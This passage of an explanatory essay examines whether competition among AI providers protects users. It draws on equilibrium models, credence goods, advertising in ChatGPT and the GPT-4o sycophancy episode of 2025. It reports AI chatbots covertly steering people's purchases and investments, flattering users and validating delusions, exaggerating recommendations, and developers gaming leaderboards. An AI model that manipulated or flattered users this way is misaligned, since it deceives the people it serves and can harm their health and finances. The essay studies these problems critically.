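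If each lawyer acts as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent client and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", she is therefore indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the example assumes that she acquits. Her average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everybody, whereas full information would give her 2. The lawyers' opposed interests help her only if each lawyer expects the other to reveal what he hides.

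*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much a user can gain from a single misaligned provider. She has to guess a list of yes-or-no facts, and the provider wants her to answer "yes" as often as possible. Suppose a fact is true with probability 0.3. The provider says "yes" whenever it is true and in three sevenths of the cases where it is false, so a "yes" is right half the time and she is willing to accept it. She is then right 70% of the time, the same as if she had always answered "no". The provider's best strategy leaves her no better off than having no AI if the facts are independent, though she may gain something if they are related, up to half of what she had without it.

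### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of AI judgements comes closer to a person's judgement than any single AI's does. They used a language model to score 1,000 ethical scenarios from 0 to 100, with instructions to answer as an ordinary person relying on common sense. These scores stood in for the user's utility. They then had another model reword the instructions in 100 ways and treated each rewording as a provider. With all 100 providers, the best combination had an error about 52% lower than the best single provider's. In a similar test against average human ratings of films in the MovieLens database, the error was about 75% lower. They chose the weights using some of the scenarios or films and measured the error on others.

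On average, the best combination gave weight to only about 18 of the 100 providers for ethics and 26 for films. An equally weighted average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single provider. This suggests that the simulated providers shared errors that equal weighting did not remove. The results were similar with more varied providers, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and fans of different film genres.

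The weakness of the plain average matters because one reason to expect real markets to satisfy the condition relies on that average. If every developer aims at the user's utility and misses in a random direction, the misses should average out. Collina and colleagues prove that this works with enough providers, but the number can be large. With three actions and three states of the world, their formula requires 295 independent providers to be 95% sure of an ε of 0.1. For the 11 developers that Chilson counted, the formula gives an ε of about 0.52. The resulting guarantee of losing no more than 1.04 rules nothing out on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error might be much smaller, but real developers use similar data and methods, so their misses are unlikely to be independent.

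In a harder test, Collina and colleagues tried to reproduce individual Americans' answers to survey questions on subjects such as gender, race and climate by combining the answers of nine language models. The best combination was consistently closer to each person's answers than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models. But they measured average error, which can be low even when the error on one important decision is large. The theorems depend on the largest error for any action in any state.

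*Emergent Alignment via Competition* also computes equilibria for small invented markets and one based on MovieLens, each with up to five or six providers. In the simulation, each provider first offered the advice that suited it best, and the user picked the best offer for her. The other providers then took turns making offers that both they and the user preferred, until none could. The user's utility never fell below the guaranteed level and was usually above it. In a few cases it exactly equalled that level, so the bound can't be improved in general. In most cases, much of the improvement came from adding a second provider. The conference version adds that competition does not always help when the market alignment condition fails.

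### Many users with different preferences

The original model has one user, or many who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things. The paper compares personalised AIs, which can treat each user differently, with anonymous ones that follow the same rule for everyone, such as an AI model that anyone can download.

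Their weak market alignment condition splits each provider's utility into parts, one for each user's decision. For each user, some non-negative combination of the parts that concern her must be close to her own utility. This is roughly the original condition applied to one user at a time. The strong condition requires each provider's utility to be close to a non-negative combination of the users' utilities. A provider may then care more about some users than others, but it cannot gain by making one user worse off unless another benefits.

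With personalised AIs, the weak condition is enough to protect every user. If any user were getting bad advice, some provider would gain by offering her better advice without affecting its dealings with anyone else. The guarantee covers only information that the relevant providers have in common, so a provider could still withhold information that only it has.

With anonymous AIs, the weak condition can leave everyone uninformed. Suppose two shopkeepers, Farah and Gil, can each stock one of 100 products or order nothing. The right product is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and ordering nothing is worth 0.02. Without advice, a guess is worth 0.01 on average, so they order nothing. One AI provider has invested in Farah's shop. It gets 1/3 if she chooses correctly and 2/3 if Gil orders nothing. The other provider has invested in Gil's shop and has the same payoffs with the shopkeepers swapped.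 If both AIs reveal nothing, each provider gets 2/3. A provider that released an informative AI would inform both shopkeepers and get only 1/3, so neither provider releases one.

If the providers can personalise, one tells Farah the answer and the other tells Gil. Both shopkeepers do well, while each provider gets 1/3, half of what it got by staying silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic pricing result in which rival firms that can set a separate price for each customer drive down one another's prices.

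The strong condition would rule out these investors, since each gains from keeping a user ignorant. If the strong condition holds and the AIs can reveal everything they know, anonymous AIs also protect every user. A given user loses at most 2ε/w, where w is the largest weight any provider gives her, so a user whom every provider nearly ignores has almost no guarantee. An anonymous AI can also recreate personalisation by asking users who they are at the start of the conversation, which uses one round.

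In an anonymous market, a new user with unusual preferences can also leave existing users worse off. In one example, a provider gives its only user full information, and she gets the maximum utility of 1. Then a second user joins, and the provider benefits greatly if he does nothing. Because the provider can't inform one user without informing the other, it stops informing both, and the first user's utility falls to 2/3. With personalised AIs, the original users keep their guarantees whoever joins.

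The case for personalisation is weaker outside the model, where users have to find out how good an AI is. A journalist or auditor can test an AI once on behalf of everyone who uses it, but if each user gets a different AI, she can learn much less about her own from other people's experience.

Collina and colleagues again used survey data to test both conditions, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of models approximated each group's opinions fairly well, and adding models improved the fit. Among political groups, the very conservative were consistently the hardest to match. The error was about 30–40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one.

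The weight w was the bigger problem for anonymous AIs. With a single provider, the multiplier 1/w for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to over 10,000, depending on the model. Even at 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7. Adding one or two more models reduced the multiplier by orders of magnitude, because different models covered different groups. The models in this test were not competing, and their "utility" was the probability they gave to each survey answer. The test is therefore about how opinions vary among models, not about the commercial interests of the companies that make them.

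### How the assumptions compare with real markets

In both papers, users know how well each AI will serve them before they choose one. This is a much stronger assumption than that users can notice a bad product, which real users often struggle to do. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model requires users to draw correct conclusions from whatever the AIs tell them.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, show that much can change without that knowledge. In their model, software acting for a user compares recommendations from several platforms. A platform gains when users choose it and get something valuable, and it can exaggerate how well an item suits them. Users discover an item's true value only after consuming it. If nobody keeps track of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform describes every item as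 perfect and users in effect choose at random.

Zheng and colleagues then let each user's software record how much a platform has exaggerated and discount its later claims. This helps, but each platform needs its own record, and the user can add to only one at a time. Suppose a user's original platform gives her items worth 0.5, and she gains access to 19 more. One of them offers items worth 1 and the rest offer nothing of value, but all of them claim to be perfect. Over her first ten choices, she averages at most 0.15, which is less than she would have got by staying with her original platform. With enough further choices she can do better than if she had stayed, but the number she needs grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

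In a simulated market, the records raised users' average utility above what the original platform gave them. In a test built on Amazon data, the records corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed on the original platform. In Collina and colleagues' model, an extra provider can make the market alignment condition easier to meet but never harder. However, users who have to learn from experience also have to check that extra provider.

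The commitment assumption fits a model with fixed weights better than it fits the product built around that model. Developers replace models, deployers rewrite the models' instructions, and a company could serve users a cheaper model than the one they tested. If a provider can change its AI after winning a customer, the AI's honesty during the trial guarantees little about its later behavior. Collina and colleagues expect theories without commitment to become more relevant as AI agents remember more and adapt over time.

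Providers may also never reach an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite proofs by Hossain and colleagues that in games of this type, with several informed parties, even computing one party's best response is intractable in general. Companies can compete without solving the game exactly, and the simulated markets settled through simple trial and error. But those markets allowed only a handful of actions, far fewer than a chatbot has in a conversation.

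Finally, the utilities in the model depend only on the user's decision and the state of the world. They omit the subscription price, computing costs and the value of the user's data, and competition over these could lead providers to behave differently than the model predicts. In the simulations of *Moloch's Bargain*, for example, language models competed for audiences, and a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing.

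The theorems also do not protect third parties, since a fraudster whose interests fit the condition gets the same guarantee as any other user. But the limit on what competition can remove also applies to providers' refusal to assist fraud. If every provider loses by helping, because it dislikes fraud or because a court would make it pay, then none gains by being the first to do so, and all can keep refusing. A single capable provider with no scruples or fear of the courts could be enough to end the refusals, just as the insurer's AI ended the needless prescriptions.

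## Users who cannot judge the product, cannot leave or do not pay

Outside the models of Collina and colleagues, buyers often learn how good an AI product is only after choosing it, or never learn. This undermines premise 1 of the argument from competition, that users can tell how well a product serves them. It also weakens the next two premises, because someone who sees no fault in a product has no reason to leave it or to pay for a better one.

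### What buyers can and cannot check

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market where buyers cannot recognise them. His main example was used cars. A bad one is a "lemon" in American slang. Suppose half of AI bookkeeping assistants are careful and check every entry twice. They are worth £20 a month to a shopkeeper and cost £15 a month to run. The other half are careless, worth £8 and cost £3. A shopkeeper who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, which is £14. Careful assistants lose money at that price, so their developers withdraw them or remove the checks. Shopkeepers soon realise that only careless assistants are left and pay no more than £8, although each would have paid more than £15 for a careful one.

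Careful assistants can stay on the market if they make up at least seven twelfths of the total, because the average value then reaches £15.

Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can prevent the collapse. But a brand protects buyers only if they eventually discover bad quality, as in Klein and Leffler's account of reputation. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* that buyers of some services never discover it. A patient whose surgeon removes a healthy appendix feels much the same afterwards as one whose appendix was diseased. Darby and Karni called such qualities "credence" qualities, because the buyer must take them on trust.

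How easily users can judge an AI's answer depends on the task. Someone who asks for a train time soon finds out whether it was right. Users can also quickly see whether code runs, though a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Medical advice is much harder to check because most coughs clear up whatever the patient does. Someone who asks for help with their will may never learn that a clause was badly drafted, because the will takes effect after their death.

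Competition can lower prices in such markets without making sellers honest. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies a standard model of credence goods in which experts compete for customers. In the version where experts are liable if they fail to solve the customer's problem, they undercut one another until they earn little more than they could elsewhere. They still charge all customers for the expensive treatment, even those who need only the cheap one. Customers expect this, so they compare experts only by the price of the expensive treatment. A developer that charges by the amount of computing could similarly bill for long reasoning on an easy question.

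People might still sense when advice is bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about physics, probability and logic. In the first of four experiments, students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others.

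Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted. By the fourth conversation, the accurate adviser persuaded 95% of those who had disagreed with it, and the inaccurate one persuaded 35%. Even so, when the inaccurate adviser challenged students on a fifth question they felt unsure about, it persuaded 61% of them. Without feedback, people did not learn. They followed a consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. The advisers had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, unlike ordinary assistants, but the experiment suggests that users of credence services will struggle to tell good products from bad ones by talking to them.

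### Hidden steering

A developer or deployer can exploit this by steering users towards what it wants them to choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored" and varied how the shop promoted those books. Afterwards, they asked participants if they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured.

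| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

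Chance alone would give 20% in the first column. Conversation had a much stronger effect than placement, and labels made no statistically significant difference to the effect of conversation. Hiding the persuasion roughly halved its effect over chance, so a company that wants to avoid notice has to accept less influence.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably no worse than the others. People who had chosen under persuasion were just as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. When they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect users' choices, but not that users lost much as a result.

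A smaller study had similar results with everyday tasks. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (The Media Online, 2026), written by the study's researchers, describes how they gave 179 people one of three chatbots. One of the chatbots put undisclosed advertising in its replies. When asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, it would recommend a particular calorie-tracking app. Most participants did not recognise that it was manipulating them.

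Political opinions seem much harder to shift in secret. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

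Covert argument probably did so little partly because most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and partly because these users already had a view. Someone shopping for a book has asked for a recommendation and may have no firm preference. Jones and colleagues found that people who began less confident were easier to persuade. Covert steering is therefore more worrying for purchases and unfamiliar decisions than for settled convictions. A one-point shift could still matter in a close election if it came from a provider with a very large share of users. Competition would offset that shift only if rivals leaned the other way.

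Even when AI persuades people openly, the effect fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted participants again that September. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside such studies. This is somewhat reassuring about politics, but less so about shopping, where a nudge only has to last until the user pays.

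### Warnings, tests and rankings

Users may resist steering better if they know about it. In two studies with 3,208 people in total, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that users were less susceptible after a general warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a simple label did little, but that showing users the chatbot's persuasive instructions word for word reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues it covered. Schools, newspapers or rival companies could give the general warning without a new law, but the instructions have to come from the company doing the steering, which has the least reason to publish them.

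Independent testers can discover some things that users can't. A single user sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with, but a tester can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times, with and without a sponsor, and count how often the answer changes. However, Salvi and colleagues warn that outsiders find it hard to audit these systems without access to their objectives and logs.

Public rankings are the best-known form of testing, and developers have learned to game them. Chatbot Arena became the leading ranking by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

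Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant has a true score of 1,300, but random variation in the votes gives each measurement a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 independent measurements will then average about 1,320. A rival that submits one equally good model will average 1,300 and appear worse.

Developers can also train on data from the Arena itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited additional data of this kind could improve a model's performance by up to 112% in relative terms on a test set drawn from the same source. It also found that such advantages led models to fit what the Arena rewards rather than improve in general.

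These abuses also show that rankings influence what developers build, since developers wouldn't submit 27 variants to a ranking that customers ignored. A ranking that measured the right thing could do much to restore premise 1. Limits on private testing and a rule that every score stays public would help. But visitors' votes are the wrong measure for credence services, because the voters can't judge the advice either. Doctors and lawyers would have to grade the answers. There is good evidence that developers respond to scores, but much less evidence that ordinary users rely on them to choose a medical or legal assistant.

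### Market shares and second assistants

Premise 2, that users can leave for a rival, is better supported. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* reports Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's share of the world's AI assistant market fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026. By then, Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%, up from 3% five months earlier.

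Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The May figures give a score of about 3,060. In December 2024, ChatGPT and Gemini alone contributed almost 4,600. The market is therefore much less concentrated than it was, but still highly concentrated under the guidelines.

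ChatGPT's lead is larger when measured by visits instead of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share at more than 81% of visits to six chatbots in September 2026, counting websites and apps together. The two figures can both be right, because someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each, but almost all of her visits are to ChatGPT. Visits are probably a better guide than user counts to the position of a developer that earns money from activity.

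People also use more than one assistant. *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that 20% of chatbot users had at least two apps at the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026), 80% of people who use AI tools have tried ChatGPT and 48% have tried Gemini, so at least 28% have tried both. A second assistant makes leaving easier. It also lets a user compare two answers to the same question, which partly restores premise 1.

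*Beyond Benchmarks* gives a rough idea of how demand responds to price. In its small survey, about 35% said they would leave ChatGPT if the price rose by 25%. If they all left, revenue would fall by at least 19%, because the remaining 65% of customers, each paying 25% more, would bring in 81% of the original revenue. People often say they would leave and then stay, so the true loss would probably be smaller. But most users pay nothing, and a developer can make a free product worse without changing its price.

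### Memory as a reason to stay

Leaving an assistant may become harder as it learns more about its user, because a rival would have to learn it all again. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*, from December 2026, describes an assistant that acts without being asked and can make purchases. An OpenAI employee said his assistant had learned that his wife likes matcha and which playgrounds suit his two-year-old, and that it now suggests a family outing every Sunday.

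Suppose Leah could switch to an assistant worth £2 a month more to her than her current one. Re-entering her preferences and reconnecting her accounts would take an afternoon, which she values at £40. If she expects to use the new assistant for a year, she would gain £24 and lose £40, so she stays. Her developer could let its product fall £3.33 a month behind the rival's before she had a reason to switch.

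Developers also compete harder to win such customers, with free plans and generous limits, because they hope to keep them. New users may protect existing ones too, because a developer that has to attract new users with a good model will usually give everyone the same model, at least while the market is growing. This protection weakens when the developer can treat users differently, for example by offering its best terms only to new ones.

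Better tools for moving data are one remedy. If an import tool reduced Leah's cost of switching to £10, her developer could fall only 83p a month behind a rival before she left. Much of what an assistant remembers is text, which is easy to copy, but connections to a calendar, a shop or a bank are harder to move. Anthropic made its memory import free during the boycott of ChatGPT, though no law required it to. Smaller companies have the strongest reason to offer such tools because they have more users to gain than to lose, but they depend on the larger company to let users export their data.

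General law already helps in Europe, where people have a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company, in a form that another company's software can read. Regulators have interpreted this right as excluding conclusions the company has drawn from the data, so Leah could take her messages with her, but perhaps not the profile that made the assistant useful.

Large numbers of people can take up a rival, but it is less clear that they leave the old product. According to Sensor Tower, Claude grew from about 60 million monthly users in December 2025 to 245 million in May 2026, while ChatGPT grew from 1.05 billion to 1.11 billion. Most of Claude's new users were therefore probably new to assistants or adding a second one. The free import tool and the boycott both came during those months, so the figures don't show how much the tool contributed.

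### Advertising

Premise 3 is that developers earn their money from the people they serve. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, of whom a reported 35 million, a little over 4%, subscribed to the Plus or Pro plans. OpenAI's Sam Altman had once said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI nevertheless began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, on its free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan but not on the more expensive plans.

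OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's own rules. Advertisements must not influence answers, and they appear separately with a label. OpenAI does not sell users' data to advertisers or show advertisers their conversations. It said it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and would put users' trust ahead of revenue. While testing advertisements, it kept them away from health, mental health and politics, and from users it believed to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), anyone on the free plan could turn them off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

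OpenAI reported in August that its advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. By October it had extended advertisements to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Microsoft has run advertisements in its chatbot since 2023, Google has experimented with them, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose what they see on Facebook and Instagram, according to The Media Online.

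An OpenAI model reads the user's ChatGPT conversation and writes search queries for things the user might buy. The system finds matching advertisements, scores them and holds an auction among the best. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of a user who asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a brand's new shoes. The model might search for shoes suitable for a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two.

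Most advertisers now bid for clicks or for results such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). This gives a developer a reason to prefer answers that lead to more clicks or sales. Suppose a million users ask how to stop a dripping tap. If the answer explains the repair in full, nearly all of them fix the tap with a new washer, and 1% click on a plumber's advertisement. If the answer is vaguer, 3% click. At $2 a click, the full answer earns $20,000 and the vaguer one $60,000, even though neither mentions a plumber.

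OpenAI's rules forbid it to choose the vaguer answer for that reason. But a company could still end up giving vaguer answers without anyone deciding to, by testing two versions of a model and keeping the one with the better commercial results. Users would have trouble noticing, because each sees only one answer, so the promise that advertisements do not affect answers is itself a credence quality.

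Defenders of advertising can fairly reply that it pays for people who could not otherwise afford a good assistant, and that an advertiser-funded developer still has to compete for users because it has nothing to sell without their attention. OpenAI also has subscriptions to protect. Its $1 billion a year in advertising revenue came to less than $1 for each weekly user, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year, so damaging the product to sell more clicks would not have been worth it.

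That balance may change. *ChatGPT-Werbung erreicht Jahrestempo von 3 Milliarden Dollar*, an article on an investor site, cites a report that OpenAI plans to earn $100 billion from advertising in 2030, with 2.75 billion weekly users. That would be about $36 per user, and most of those users would presumably pay nothing.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks on an advertisement talk to an AI that represents the business. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a similar chatbot with "Sponsored" labels still led more than half of its users to a promoted book. Unlike in the experiment, users meet the business's agent only after showing interest in the product, and can go back to ChatGPT for a second opinion. Digiday reports that OpenAI does not target advertisements using what the dots assistant learns, but has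 not ruled out placing advertisements in the assistant.

Subscriptions restore premise 3 without legislation for people who buy them, and OpenAI's more expensive plans show that developers will sell an assistant without advertisements. The great majority of users, however, are on free plans. They could move to a rival with fewer advertisements, but there is little sign so far that many have left because of advertisements. ChatGPT's market share was falling long before February, and only about 17% of its daily users had seen an advertisement by May, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. OpenAI says its measures of trust have not suffered, but this is weak evidence that answers are still impartial, since people who cannot detect steering will go on trusting an assistant that steers them.

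### Deployers and employers who pay

Many people use an AI model through a business that has its own interests. A bank's customer, for example, did not choose the bank for its chatbot, and it is the bank that pays the chatbot's developer. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how far a chatbot could sway people's investment choices. Participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants knew that a bank provided it and had an interest in the outcome.

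The harm is plain here, unlike in the experiment with books, because no sensible investor would want the worse fund. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but significantly less effectively. Competition between developers could increase the harm if banks prefer the model that sells more of their funds. Competition between banks would help only if customers later discovered that they had bought the worse fund, and an investor who sees a modest gain may never wonder what the other fund would have earned.

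Users can sometimes protect themselves with a simple request. In an earlier test, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative after a gentle nudge from the business deploying them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on that test by trying short instructions that an ordinary user could add. The best one, about thirty tokens long, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero across two of OpenAI's. This is strong evidence that the remedy works in a test, but the user has to suspect steering, and the deployer must not have told its model to ignore such requests.

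The buyer and the user are also different people when an employer chooses the assistant. Suppose a call centre picks one because it shortens calls from six minutes to five and scores each worker's tone of voice. Femi, who answers the phones, would prefer one that gives him accurate answers and doesn't report on him. He can't switch assistants without changing jobs, and if he is unhappy, the developer loses nothing unless his employer cares.

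Employers often do care whether a tool serves their staff, since bad tools make staff slower and more likely to leave. A large company can also judge a product better than an individual user can, because it can run a trial with a hundred people and check the results, and it can negotiate a contract. Buying for staff may therefore strengthen premise 1 but weaken premise 3. Employers' and workers' interests are closest on accuracy and furthest apart on monitoring and workload. A call centre could let its workers test the products and vote before it signs a contract, and unions could bargain over what the assistant records. These steps don't need a new law, but workers with little bargaining power may get neither.

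## Users who prefer what harms them

A user who can judge an assistant, leave it and pay for it herself may still choose one that is bad for her. This contradicts premise 5 of the argument from competition, that what users choose is good for them. The main evidence against the premise concerns sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts warrant. If Priya asks an assistant about opening a second flower stall, she may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant and go back to that assistant, even though on reflection she would rather have known that the new site floods every winter.

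### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally released an assistant like this on 24 and 25 April 2025, in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential.

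OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company trains its models on several reward signals, which score things like accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it separately.

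A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer about Priya's stall 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

Honest = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

Flattering = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w exceeds 0.375. If w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.1, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone. After both, w is 0.4, and the flattering answer scores 0.66 to the honest answer's 0.64.

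Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version liked it. It also did well on automated tests, though none of the tests used to decide launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because users had reacted well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

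*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version every day. This return rate had by then become an important measure of success at the company. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

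Complaints began as soon as the update reached everyone, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch.

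### What the market corrected

The speed of the rollback counts in the market's favour. OpenAI withdrew a product that had done well on the company's own measures within three days because users complained, without an order from a court or regulator. With 500 million weekly users and several capable rivals, it had much to lose from a reputation for flattery. The complaints also show that plenty of people dislike being flattered, at least when they notice it. Anthropic, one of those rivals, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a company that wanted to do better than OpenAI already had the means.

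But users were objecting to flattery so crude that it was funny. OpenAI went back to a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. The company kept it because it was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding. Since March, Altman had been receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The outcry in April therefore led OpenAI to replace the version that embarrassed it with one that flattered people less conspicuously.

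Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, among them Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI. These cases cannot show how often a chatbot causes a crisis, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this estimate does not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

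The figure does show why an A/B test could miss such harm. In a test with 10,000 users, about seven would show these signs. If a new version doubled that number, the seven additional users would be too few to noticeably affect an average. If they came back every day for hours, they would slightly improve the new version's score.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusions, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. Many users were still unhappy. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who described the old model as "like a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o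 temporarily for paying users, and the company ended outside developers' access to it in February 2026.

These users clearly preferred the model that experts considered less safe, but it is less clear that the preference was bad for them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of them. Other posts came from people who had spent months building their work around GPT-4o's quirks and lost the model without notice. Some people objected mainly to having no say, and one compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who pulls away a child's plate. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a larger set of about 57,000 posts and found that 30% concerned people's experiences with the model or their trust in OpenAI. A writer who has lost a good collaborator has a reasonable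 complaint, even if a psychiatrist considers the replacement safer.

However, the complaint is harder to interpret because users can become attached to a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its retirement. If so, the product creates some of the demand for itself, which is Russell's worry about algorithms that reshape what people want.

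In October 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model was not connecting with users. One of the goals accompanying his message was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company let customers choose among personalities for ChatGPT, including a friendly one. This is fairly direct evidence that competition can push a developer back towards validating users after it has moved away from doing so. This effect was limited, since OpenAI kept GPT-5, also offered a "candid" personality, and eventually retired GPT-4o despite the protests.

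### Flattery in personal conflicts

One company's experience cannot show whether sycophancy generally harms people who like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested this in two steps.

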